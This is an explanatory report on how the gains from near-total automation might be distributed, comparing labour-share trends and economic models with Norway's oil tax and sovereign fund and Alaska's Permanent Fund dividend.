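# How Different Political Economies Would Distribute the Gains from Near-Total Automation

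## How people would be paid if machines did almost all the work

Near-total automation means that machines can do almost all paid work at lower cost than people. No country has reached it. Economists study it because wages distribute most of what an economy produces, and if machines took over the work, some other institution would have to distribute it. Partial versions of such institutions already exist. Norway saves its oil income in a state fund, Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend, the Gulf monarchies share oil money through public jobs and services, and China's state owns much of the country's industry. Newer proposals include giving the public shares in AI companies, taxing AI profits, and distributing computing power.

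### How income reaches people now

Households get money from work, from things they own (dividends, interest, rent and business profits) and from government pensions and benefits, which economists call transfers. Transfers also depend heavily on wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that rich countries raise most of their revenue from labour income. A collapse in wages would therefore shrink the budget for transfers just as more people came to need them.

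The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, land and other assets. In the United States the labour share is at a record low. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, putting the country on track for its first year below half since records began in 1929. Other measures give somewhat different numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share in nonfarm business falling from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026.

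AI cannot explain most of that fall in labor's share of national income. The share held between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to drop in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Barr covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). There has also been no wave of layoffs so far. International Business Times reported that weekly claims for unemployment benefits had dropped to their lowest level in decades by early December 2026. But profits have recently grown much faster than the economy. Corporate earnings rose 23% in the year to the third quarter, while the economy grew 6% before adjusting for inflation, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026).

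Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the economy doubles and the labour share drops from 55% to 40%, workers as a group still earn 45% more. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would now raise average American wages while reducing labour's share. It adds that inequality would still rise, because so few people own much capital.

### Who owns the rest

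Almost everyone has some labour to sell. As Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) write in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, "everyone has exactly one brain". Skills differ, but people can't accumulate labour and leave it to their children as they can with capital.

The usual measure of such differences is the Gini coefficient. It is the average income gap between all possible pairs of people in a country, divided by twice the average income. It is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec and his co-authors give a Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. They take all three figures from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel.

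The figures for wealth and shares are rougher than they look. Trammell first gave 0.83 for wealth, and lowered it after the bank report behind it went offline. The figure for shares is an inference from group totals: the wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public stock that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the bottom half own 1%. Assuming that everyone within a group owns the same amount gives a Gini of 0.90, but holdings within the top 1% are very unequal, so the true number is probably higher. Neither figure is close enough to a boundary for these errors to affect the argument. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% hold no stock.

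Concentrated ownership of an asset adds little to income inequality if the asset earns only a small share of total income. Trammell and Patel give the example of carrots, most of which are grown by two firms in America without anyone considering this a cause of inequality. Capital as a whole has historically earned between 20% and 40% of income in rich countries. If that share rose towards 100%, and everyone's wealth earned the same rate of return, the American income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the American Gini to exceed 0.75, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and cheap houses in places like Kansas City would be of little use in an economy of robot factories.

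### When the labour share would collapse

Whether capital's share would rise that far depends on whether people remain a bottleneck. As long as machines need people, adding machines makes each machine worth less and each worker's labor worth more, so wages keep their share of income. A third hammer, for example, is little use to someone with two hands. Economists call such inputs complements. If machines can do the job alone, they are substitutes for people, and adding more of them no longer protects labor's share in this way.

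Growiec and colleagues build the distinction into a model with three inputs:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is output, K is physical capital (buildings, ordinary machines, chips and robots), H is human cognitive work, and AI is software. The inner function, G, combines people and software to produce instructions, and the outer function, F, combines those instructions with the equipment that carries them out. Instructions and equipment are always complements, since neither produces anything without the other. The scenarios differ in how people and software combine inside G.

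If AI remains a tool that people use, software becomes plentiful while human thought stays scarce. Income goes to what is scarce, so software's share falls towards zero, and workers and owners of physical capital divide the rest much as they did before AI.

If AI can do some essential tasks unaided but not others, workers crowd into the tasks that still need them. Those tasks become expensive relative to the rest of production, as haircuts and schooling have relative to televisions, and take up a growing share of spending. Output rises much more than it would if AI were only a tool, and inequality may rise for longer, but wages eventually settle at a substantial share of income again.

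Once no essential task needs a person, software can supply all the instructions, and anyone can copy it onto any free chip in moments. The supply of physical capital, such as chips and robots, then limits output. Its share of income tends toward 100%, while the shares going to human work and AI software tend toward zero.

The less obvious result is that software's share vanishes. If that is right, a public stake in the companies that write the models would eventually pay less than a stake in chips, data centres and robots. But the result holds only in the long run, and the authors allow that software's share may soar for a time first. They also assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes, and deliberately leave out monopoly power. A company that controlled the only good model could presumably still charge for it, however many chips there were.

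People might still earn decent wages in this scenario. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy where computers can do any job and a worker is worth the computing power that the worker saves. That is more than nothing as long as computing power has other uses. Average wages in the model end up higher than before, but they stop growing with the economy. Restrepo's high-end figure for all human brains together is perhaps 10^28 operations a second, and he cites an estimate that computers could one day reach 10^54. If pay follows computing power, wages become a negligible share of total income, even if some jobs are still done only by people.

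### Why wages might hold on

The main argument against collapse is that some services are valuable because a person provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas compares the change with the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. As food became cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and jobs shifted to providing them. Imas expects jobs to move next into teaching, care, hospitality, craft and similar work. He points out that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the gap is considerably larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. In an experiment with art prints, exclusivity added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to that of AI-made work.

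This is decent evidence that the taste exists, but weaker evidence of how large it would be under near-total automation. Rich households buy human teaching and cooking today partly because no machine does either as well, so we can't tell from their spending what they would buy if one did. Imas claims only that labour's share may shrink, though not to nothing.

The logic can go further than he takes it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), in which Trammell returns to the subject, describes people who could get ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most one from live human performance. If goods multiply without limit and performers do not, additional goods eventually become worth almost nothing to anyone. People then spend nearly all their money on concerts, and the labour share of income approaches 100%.

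Trammell does not believe this will happen. The money could instead go to other scarce things, such as beaches, land and patented goods, or to contests such as arms races, where each side wants more than the other no matter how much both have. A concert also takes up an evening, which people may prefer to spend on machine-made entertainment far better than anything available today. Wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of American GDP, so this sector would have to grow a great deal. He adds that a labour share stuck at 5%, or one that went mostly to a few stars, would leave ordinary people in much the same position as a share of zero.

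Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that labour's share can reach zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital keeps accumulating forever without its return falling too low to attract savings. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because it makes last year's chips obsolete and investors want compensation for that. He finds it plausible that capital's share could stop at 60%, 70% or 80%. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) has labour's share settling at about 40% if automation brings no new tasks for people and about 60% if new tasks fully offset it, though such results depend mostly on how many new tasks the modeller assumes.

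The labour share could fall to near zero under particular assumptions. Nobody has shown that they will hold, but they come close to the definition of near-total automation. Even if the labour share were 20% to 40%, as in Albrecht's figures, people would lose a large amount of income that they used to receive as pay, unless they received it some other way.

### Normal returns and rents

How much of that income a government could tax away without discouraging investment depends on the kind of income. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return on capital from economic rent. The normal return is the minimum an investor needs, given the risk, to make an investment, and rent is anything above that. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and nobody would build it for a return of less than $8 million a year. If it earns $20 million a year, $8 million is normal return and $12 million is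 rent. A tax could take the whole $12 million and the data centre would still be worth building, but if the tax also cut into the $8 million, fewer data centres would be built.

Rents come from something that others cannot easily copy, such as an oil field, a patent, a well-placed site or a monopoly. AI rents are those that go to the owners of AI models, chips and data centres and to the firms that use them. They are hard to identify in practice because a profit that only makes up for an investor's other losses looks the same in the accounts. An investor who backed ten AI companies and lost everything on nine, for example, may need an enormous profit on the tenth to break even.

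Rents might also not account for most of the income that workers lost. If many firms could build chips and robots freely, competition would push their earnings down towards the normal return. Nearly all income could then go to physical capital, with little of it as rent. Oil states have had it easier because more of their oil income is rent, and a ranking of taxes on AI has to start from this difference.

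### What a public payment would amount to

Two fractions determine how much of this income gets to people through a public body. The public share is the fraction of non-labour income that the body receives, through tax or ownership. The payout share is the fraction of its receipts that it passes on, in cash or services. Then:

payment per person = public share × payout share × non-labour income ÷ population

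Non-labour income here should mean what remains after paying to replace worn-out equipment. That cost is large for AI because the graphics chips that run it lose about 30% of their value a year, according to an estimate that Trammell and Patel cite.

A hypothetical economy of 100 people has a total income of $5 million a year. Everyone works for the same wage, and ten people own all the assets. At a labour share of 55%, wages come to $27,500 each and non-labour income to $2.25 million. A public body takes 30% of the non-labour income and divides half of what it takes equally among everyone, so each person gets 0.30 × 0.50 × $2,250,000 ÷ 100, or $3,375. Someone without assets therefore has an income of $30,875. If the labour share fell to 5% and everything else stayed the same, that person would receive $2,500 in wages and $7,125 from the public body, for a total of $9,625.

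| Labour share | Total income | Public share × payout share | Wage | Payment | Income of a person without assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $5 million | 30% × 50% | $27,500 | $3,375 | $30,875 |
| 5% | $5 million | 30% × 50% | $2,500 | $7,125 | $9,625 |
| 5% | $5 million | 75% × 80% | $2,500 | $28,500 | $31,000 |
| 5% | $15 million | 30% × 50% | $7,500 | $21,375 | $28,875 |

If nothing else changes, the payment doubles, but people without assets still lose more than two thirds of their income. The public body can replace that lost income by taking 75% of the income from assets and paying out 80% of what it takes. Each of the ten owners would then keep $118,750 from the assets, down from $157,500 before automation, and would probably object. Growth makes the problem much easier to solve. If automation also triples total income, the old rates almost restore the old standard of living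 for people without assets and leave each owner with $997,500.

The terms of the formula affect one another. A public share that takes part of normal returns will discourage investment and shrink the income it applies to. Growiec and colleagues also subtract the returns on foreign-owned capital and AI when calculating what a country's residents receive. A country that rents all its AI from foreign companies may have little income at home to share.

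Any arrangement for sharing the returns therefore has to settle how the public body collects them, whether by taxing them, owning the assets or both. It also has to settle who holds the assets and the money in the meantime (a ministry, an independent fund, a ruling family or the citizens themselves), whether people are paid in cash, services or jobs, and how much the state keeps. The formula leaves out who has the power to change these rules. That may matter more than any of the other questions to people who can no longer withhold their work, and whose government may come to neglect them because it does not need them.

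## Norway: taxing oil heavily and saving the proceeds

Norway's state takes most of the profit from the country's oil and gas, and private companies have kept investing there for half a century. A 1963 law made the state the owner of offshore oil and gas (Leerberg, Brøvig and Espeland, *Norway*, 2022). The first big discovery came six years later, so no company had oil to lose when the state set its terms. The state collects its share by taxing the oil companies, owning part of many fields, and holding about two thirds of the shares in Equinor, the largest producer.

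### Taxing the profit from a field

Oil companies pay the ordinary company tax of 22% and a special petroleum tax of 71.8%, according to Norskpetroleum's official guide, *The petroleum tax system*. The combined rate is 78%, because a company subtracts its ordinary tax from its profit before calculating the special tax. On 100 kroner of profit, it pays 22 kroner in ordinary tax and 71.8% of the remaining 78, or 56 kroner, in special tax.

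Companies accept a 78% tax because of how it treats their costs. Under the special tax, a company deducts the full cost of an investment in the year it is made. If the company's income is too low to use the whole deduction, the state refunds the special tax value of the loss the following year. In effect, the state pays for 71.8% of the investment and later takes 71.8% of the income. The ordinary tax is less generous, since companies must spread the deduction over six years and can only carry losses forward.

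Suppose a company that already earns money from other Norwegian fields spends 12 billion kroner on a new one. The field then brings in 5 billion a year for five years and costs 1 billion a year to run.

| Billion kroner | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Running costs | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Investment | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Cash before tax | −12 | 4 | 8 |
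| Ordinary tax (22%) | −0.44 | 0.44 | 1.76 |
| Special tax (71.8%) | −8.30 | 2.56 | 4.48 |
| Cash left for the company | −3.26 | 1.00 | 1.76 |

The negative taxes in the first year are savings on the tax the company owes for its other fields. In each later year, the company subtracts 1 billion of running costs and 2 billion of the original investment from its income, and pays ordinary tax of 22% on the remaining 2 billion. It has already deducted the investment for the special tax, so it subtracts only the running costs and the ordinary tax, and pays 71.8% of the remaining 3.56 billion.

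The state ends up with 6.24 billion of the 8 billion profit, but the company's rate of return is still good because it has put in only 3.26 billion of its own money. The field returns about 20% a year before tax and about 16% after the ordinary tax, and adding the special tax leaves the return at about 16%. The special tax therefore raises 4.48 billion without making the field any less worth building. If a field earned only the normal return after ordinary tax, the company would still earn that return under the special tax, and the state would only get its contribution back with the same return. Economists admire this design because the special tax falls only on rent. The ordinary tax does reduce the normal return, as it does in every other Norwegian industry.

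Sharing losses also helps when a large profit from one field only makes up for failures elsewhere. An oil company can deduct the cost of a dry well from its income on other fields, so the state can tax successful fields heavily while still accounting for the cost of failures. But taxpayers bear most of that cost.

The tax authorities also need to know what the oil was worth. Companies often sell it to their own affiliates, and could move profit out of Norway by setting a low price. A public body, the Petroleum Price Council, therefore sets the oil prices that companies must use for tax. For gas, the authorities use actual sales prices.

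Parliament softened the tax under pressure when oil demand collapsed in 2020, letting companies deduct 124 kroner from the special tax base for every 100 they invested. The concession covered investments in 2020 and 2021, and later spending on projects that companies submitted plans for before 2023. Many projects qualified, though Parliament has since cut the extra deduction from 24% to 12.4%.

### Owning part of the oil

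The state also owns shares in individual fields and pipelines through a portfolio called the State's Direct Financial Interest. These stakes amount to about 30% of the country's oil and gas reserves, according to Petoro, the state company that manages them. The state pays its share of each field's costs and receives its share of the income, like any other partner. OE Digital's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b* reports a valuation of 1.41 trillion kroner for the portfolio.

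If the state held 30% of the field in the example, it would receive 2.4 billion of the profit as an owner and 4.37 billion in tax on the rest. Its total would be 6.77 billion, or 85% of the profit.

Ownership brings in a large part of the money. Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues* gives these estimates for 2025:

| Source of state petroleum income, 2025 | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
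| Taxes on profit | 373 | 57% |
| Direct stakes in fields | 239 | 36% |
| Equinor dividend | 35 | 5% |
| Environmental taxes and area fees | 9 | 1% |
| Total | 656 | |

A country that copied only the 78% tax would forgo about two fifths of what Norway collects from oil. It would also avoid some risk, since direct stakes in oil fields require the state to invest capital and bear the loss when a field does poorly.

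### From the oil fields to foreign shares

All this money goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which Norwegians call the oil fund. Despite its name, the fund doesn't pay pensions. Each year the government withdraws enough from it to cover the gap between its spending and its non-petroleum income.

Parliament passes the law that governs the fund and votes on the budget. The finance ministry sets the investment rules, and a branch of the central bank, Norges Bank Investment Management, buys and sells the assets. The fund may invest only outside Norway. Spending all the oil money at home would push up prices and the exchange rate, which would hurt other Norwegian exporters, and a large domestic fund would also tempt politicians to rescue favoured companies. The fund may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any one company, so it is usually a small shareholder with a claim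 on profits but little say over how companies earn them.

A spending rule limits withdrawals from the fund to its expected average return after inflation. The government estimated that return at 4% when it adopted the rule in 2001, and lowered the estimate to 3% from the 2018 budget. If the estimate is right, the fund keeps its purchasing power indefinitely. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* recommends withdrawing less than 3% in normal years so that the state can spend more in a slump, and calculates that withdrawing 2.7% in normal years would average about 3% over time.

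The rule applies to a smoothed measure of the draw, which excludes one-off revenue and the effects of booms and slumps. In the original 2026 budget, this measure was 579 billion kroner. The planned transfer was only 452 billion, mainly because a change in the timing of tax payments brought in extra revenue that year. The ministry expected the fund to receive 521 billion from petroleum and 461 billion in interest and dividends. On those figures, the fund's payout share was about 46%, excluding changes in the market value of its investments.

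### What Norwegians get

Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, reported in *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) that the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026. Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) puts it at $2.3 trillion. That is roughly 3.9 million kroner, or $410,000, for each of Norway's about 5.6 million residents.

No resident can withdraw that sum or sell a share of it, and the state has already promised pensions worth more than half the value of the fund. The finance ministry valued the state retirement pensions that Norwegians had earned by the start of 2026 at 11,496 billion kroner.

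The government proposed using 608.4 billion kroner of oil money in 2027 (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). A parliamentary deal in November added 7.4 billion. The total is about 110,000 kroner ($11,500) per resident. In the 2026 budget, the oil money used equalled 26.8% of state spending.

Norwegians receive this money mostly through public services and social insurance. They don't get a yearly cheque, as Alaskans do. Oil money is mixed with tax revenue in the budget, so it can't be traced to particular services. According to DFØ (2026), the state's agency for financial management, 34% of the whole budget goes to national insurance, 12% to local government, 11% to hospitals and 8% to defence. National insurance pays cash to people who are old, ill, disabled or unemployed, so a healthy 40-year-old worker gets little of it.

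The November deal shows some of what the extra money is for. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) lists another billion kroner for hospitals, cheaper kindergartens, a monthly public transport pass for 499 kroner in every county, a plan to cover 75% of necessary dental costs for people over 75, and a cut in the price of diesel. These measures suit people with particular needs better than an equal payment would, but parliament decides which needs to fund.

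### A fund that depends on the stock market

Norway has replaced much of its dependence on oil with dependence on the world's stock markets. Roughly 70% of the fund is in shares. It owns about 1.5% of all listed companies, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元 继续对大型科技股保持谨慎* (2026), which also calls the fund cautious about large technology stocks.

Even a cautious investor of that size owns a large stake in AI companies, because the fund's holdings broadly follow the world market, where AI chip makers and the companies that run the big data centres are among the most valuable firms. The exact figure depends on what counts as an AI company, since Microsoft and Alphabet sell AI but also earn money from office software and advertising. In an AI crash, the fund's shares would fall roughly as much as world markets, or slightly less if its caution helped.

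This exposure would help Norway if AI moved income from workers to the owners of listed companies, because Norwegians would collectively get some of that income back through the fund. The danger is a market crash while the budget relies on the fund. If the fund lost a third of its value, the draw planned for 2027 would equal 4.2% of what remained, well above the 3% guideline, without any increase in spending.

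Smaller swings are routine. NRK reported that the fund lost 670 billion kroner in value in the third quarter of 2026, more than the whole draw planned for 2027. The rule allows for such swings by letting governments adjust spending gradually over several years. This protects hospital budgets from sudden falls in the stock market, but a government could also keep overspending for some time after a lasting fall and still claim to follow the rule.

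### Has the spending rule held?

The Nordic Page's *New Record in Oil Money Spending in Norway* (2016) noted that governments had rarely drawn more than 3%, although the limit was then 4%. The later cut to 3% therefore removed spending room that they had seldom used.

The year 2026 was a better test. The government raised its forecast for the average oil price from $67 a barrel to $91, ArcticToday reports, while polls showed that the government was unpopular. The state's expected petroleum income rose from 521 billion kroner to 686 billion, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Stable production and high petroleum revenues from the Norwegian continental shelf* (2026). Yet the planned withdrawal from the fund fell slightly, from 584 billion kroner to 579 billion, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026* (2026). Because the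 rule ties spending to the size of the fund, higher oil income in one year adds little to what the government may spend immediately. The extra 7.4 billion kroner that parliament agreed on in November is about 0.03% of the fund.

But a rule based on a percentage restrains spending much less when the fund grows quickly. The fund more than doubled in value between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026. In the finance ministry's original 2026 budget, the draw rose 32% in two years after adjusting for inflation, partly to pay for support to Ukraine, and its share of state spending rose from 21.5% to 26.8%, all within the rule. The ministry warns that the budget has become more vulnerable to a lasting fall in the fund's value, and suggests studying other ways to apply the rule when that value changes a lot.

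Nothing in the constitution protects the 3% limit. It is a political guideline, and a simple majority in parliament could drop it.

### Why Norway managed to save

The usual explanation is that Norway had good institutions before it had oil. It adopted its constitution in 1814 and gave all adults the vote in 1913. By the first big oil discovery in 1969, it had a competent civil service and a broad tax system. Voters were used to paying for the state and holding it to account, and officials could write a complicated tax and make foreign companies pay it.

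This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Britain also had an old democracy, an able civil service and broad taxes when it found oil in the North Sea, but it spent the money without building a comparable fund. It had far more people to share the oil among, which made saving the proceeds less attractive. Norway itself set up its fund only in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996, about 25 years after production began. Good institutions may have made the arrangement possible, but it also required a large oil income per person and a political decision that could have gone the other way.

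Norway's continued taxation of the rest of its economy probably helps keep the arrangement in place. In the original 2026 budget, these non-petroleum taxes came to 1,560 billion kroner, enough to pay for 72% of the state's non-petroleum spending. The oil fund supplements them, so a government that wasted the fund would soon have to ask Norwegians to pay more.

### What would happen without wages

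Those taxes are also why Norway is not a test of near-total automation. Most working-age adults have jobs and pay tax on their wages, and the government expects unemployment of only 2.1% in 2027.

Norway's present fund would not be enough by itself to replace the taxes and wages that near-total automation could eliminate. If automation halved the taxes from outside petroleum, the budget would lose 780 billion kroner a year. Covering that loss from the fund would raise the annual draw to about 6% of the fund's value, twice the expected return, without replacing any lost wages. The revised budget puts the 2026 draw at 12.6% of the normal output of the economy outside petroleum. If wages are about half of that output, paying out the entire draw as cash would replace only about a quarter of them, and the state would have to find other money for its services. The fund might grow much faster in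 an automated economy, and the government could also tax the owners of machines in Norway.

Most countries could not build a fund as large, either. Norway has about 0.07% of the world's people but owns 1.5% of the world's listed shares, more than twenty times what an equal split would give it. If all the world's listed shares were divided equally among everyone, each person's portion would be worth about $13,000 at today's prices, and withdrawing 3% a year would give each person about $400. For a fund of this kind to replace wages in other countries, companies would have to be worth far more, or the fund would need a claim on unlisted assets.

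The politics are just as untested. Norwegian governments have managed the fund carefully while depending on their citizens for most of their revenue and nearly all of the country's labor. Nobody knows whether they would be as careful if they no longer needed their citizens' taxes or labor.

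## Alaska: paying every resident a yearly dividend

Alaska also saves part of its oil money in a state fund, but every year since 1982 it has paid some of the fund's income directly to residents in equal amounts. The 2026 payment was $1,200 for each eligible adult and child, including $200 of "energy relief", according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

### Putting oil money out of reach

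In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay, on its Arctic coast, and legislators soon spent it. Persily (2026) recounts in *Permanent Fund Has Been Permanent for 50 Years* that public annoyance at this spending helped create the Permanent Fund. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and lease payments into the fund. The state may invest these deposits, called the principal, but would need another constitutional amendment to spend them. It can spend the rest of its oil revenue as it arrives, whereas Norway puts all of its petroleum revenue into its fund.

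The first deposit, in 1977, was $734,000. By 30 June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). That is about $124,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents, less than a third of the Norwegian figure. In the year to June 2026, oil royalties added only $535 million to the fund, while its investments earned $10.1 billion.

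In 1980 Alaska's legislature originally decided to pay residents more the longer they had lived in the state. The United States Supreme Court ruled that this denied newer residents equal protection of the law, so Alaska paid everyone the same amount instead. The first payment, in 1982, was $1,000, which legislators chose because it was a round number.

To qualify now, a person must have lived in Alaska for the entire previous calendar year. Citizens, permanent residents and refugees can receive the dividend, but people in prison for a felony cannot. Parents collect their children's payments, so a family of four gets four dividends.

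### Two rules for the same money

From 1983 to 2015 the dividend followed a formula that is still in Alaska's statutes. Under the formula, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total and divides half of that among eligible applicants. Net income includes profits from assets the fund has sold, but not gains on assets it still holds.

If the fund earns $5 billion a year for five years, its total income is $25 billion. A 21% share is $5.25 billion, and half of that is $2.625 billion. Divided among 640,000 recipients, this comes to about $4,100 each. The formula therefore gives residents roughly half of the fund's average annual income.

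In 2018 the legislature adopted a new rule that limits yearly withdrawals to 5% of the fund's average market value over five years. For the budget year that began in July 2026, the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) gives an average value of $79.9 billion and a draw of $4.0 billion.

The new rule makes the state's income steadier, because it doesn't depend on when managers sell assets. But it sets only the total, and leaves legislators to divide the money between dividends and public services. FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 37. Public Finance § 37.13.140. Income* shows the two rules next to each other in the same section of law, and they conflict. Fortune (2025) reports that the old formula would have paid about $3,800 a person in 2025. That would have cost about $2.6 billion, more than two thirds of that year's $3.8 billion draw. Legislators paid $1,000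 instead, at an expected cost of $685 million, and kept about $3.1 billion for services.

A 5% draw is also harder to sustain than Norway's 3%. The fund has to earn 5% a year plus inflation to keep its purchasing power. It fell short over the rule's first five years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings*. Over the ten years to December 2025, it returned 9.0% a year, above the 8.2% it needed.

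In the year to June 2026, the fund took in about $8.7 billion in royalties and realised income and paid out $3.8 billion. Its payout share was about 44%, close to Norway's, although the Alaskan figure counts profits from selling assets as income. Residents received less than a fifth of the payout as dividends.

### How much people get

The largest dividend paid under the formula was $2,072, in 2015. Since then, legislators have usually paid much less than the formula amount. The 2024 payment was $1,702, including $298 of energy relief (Juneau Empire, *This year's Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*).

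| Year | Payment per person | Payment under the old formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | about $2,000 |
| 2024 | $1,702 | about $3,500 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | about $3,800 |

The largest payment in nominal dollars was $3,284, in 2022. The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

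Nobody could live on these amounts alone. The 2025 dividend was about 5% of the federal poverty guideline for a single person in Alaska, which was $19,550, and four dividends were about 10% of the guideline for a family of four. By Persily's count, someone who received every dividend from 1982 through 2026 would have collected $54,000, an average of $1,200 a year. By comparison, Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, proposed a universal basic income of $1,000 a month.

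### Do people work less?

Economists generally expect people to work somewhat less when they receive money without working for it. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested for this effect in Alaska. Nearly all Alaskans get the dividend, so the state has no comparable group of people who don't. Jones and Marinescu therefore compared Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", an average of other states weighted to resemble Alaska before 1982 in employment, age, education and industries. Equitable Growth's *How does unconditional cash affect the labor market?* describes an early version made up of about 42% Utah, 34% Wyoming and 9% Washington.

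From 1982 to 2014, the share of people with jobs was almost the same in the real and the synthetic Alaska, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +3.3). The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher in the real Alaska (interval 0.4 to 3.2), an increase equal to 17% of its earlier level. Most of the increase seems to have been among married women.

To see whether such gaps could arise by chance, Jones and Marinescu ran the same comparison 1,836 times, using every state and many starting years. About 94% of these comparisons produced a larger employment gap than Alaska's, but only 2% produced a larger gap in part-time work.

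The increase in part-time work is uncertain because it depends on which states Alaska is compared with. When the study used one set of comparison states for both outcomes, the increase fell to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant, while employment was 3.2 points higher. Comparing Alaska with Washington alone almost eliminated the part-time effect. No version of the main comparison showed a large fall in employment.

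Jones and Marinescu suggest that two effects cancelled out. A study of Swedish lottery winners implies that the dividend alone should have lowered employment by 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans spend much of the money locally, which creates jobs in shops and restaurants, and other research puts that gain at about 1 point. Their explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. A fall of 1.7 points lies well inside the confidence interval, so the dividend could have lowered employment by that full amount, with no offset from local spending.

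A 2018 study by Feinberg and Kuehn, which Jones and Marinescu discuss, found that larger dividends reduced working hours. It compared Alaskans with each other, using differences in family size and changes in the dividend from year to year. This comparison misses any increase in jobs across the whole state, so the two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. In a 2017 survey, 55% of Alaskans reported that the dividend had no effect on their work, 21% reported a positive effect and 16% a negative one.

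### Spending, poverty and inequality

Studies disagree about how quickly people spend the dividend. Hsieh found in 2003 that Alaskan households spread it over the year, although the same households spent their tax refunds soon after receiving them. Kueng, using records of individual transactions, found in 2018 that people spent about 25% of the dividend on everyday goods and services within three months. High-income households spent the largest share, even though they have the least need to wait for the money.

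The effect on poverty is easier to see, because the payment adds the same amount to every resident's income. Berman and Reamey, at the University of Alaska Anchorage, estimated in 2016 that dividends kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year. Such estimates compare people's incomes with and without the payment, so they don't show what would have happened if the state had spent the money on something else, such as larger payments to poor families. Jones and Marinescu found no significant change in welfare spending after the dividend began and a possible fall in education spending, but their comparison states matched Alaska poorly on both measures.

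An equal payment also narrows the gap in income from assets. In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, Keithley (2026) reports that the richest fifth of US households averaged about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and other property income in 2024, while the middle fifth averaged about $1,300. Under the old formula, an Alaskan family of four would have received $15,200 in 2025, more than the richest fifth's average, instead of the $4,000 it did receive.

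Keithley campaigns for larger dividends and argues that cutting them hurts middle- and lower-income families most. A cut of $2,800 per person does take a larger share of income from poorer families. A family of four loses $11,200, which is 22% of a $50,000 income but about 2% of a $500,000 income, so the cut is more regressive than nearly all taxes. But poorer families may rely more on the schools and health care that the money pays for, so the net effect on them depends on how the state spends it.

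### The veto and the court case

In 2016 the legislature followed the formula and approved about $1.36 billion for dividends. Low oil prices had caused a large budget deficit, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money to avoid drawing further on the state's savings. Each person got $1,022. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but they did not hold one.

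One serving and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment puts the fund's income in the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should go to residents automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto.

The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance, because its framers wanted legislators to weigh every use of public money each year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but the court found that it didn't cover the fund's income. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

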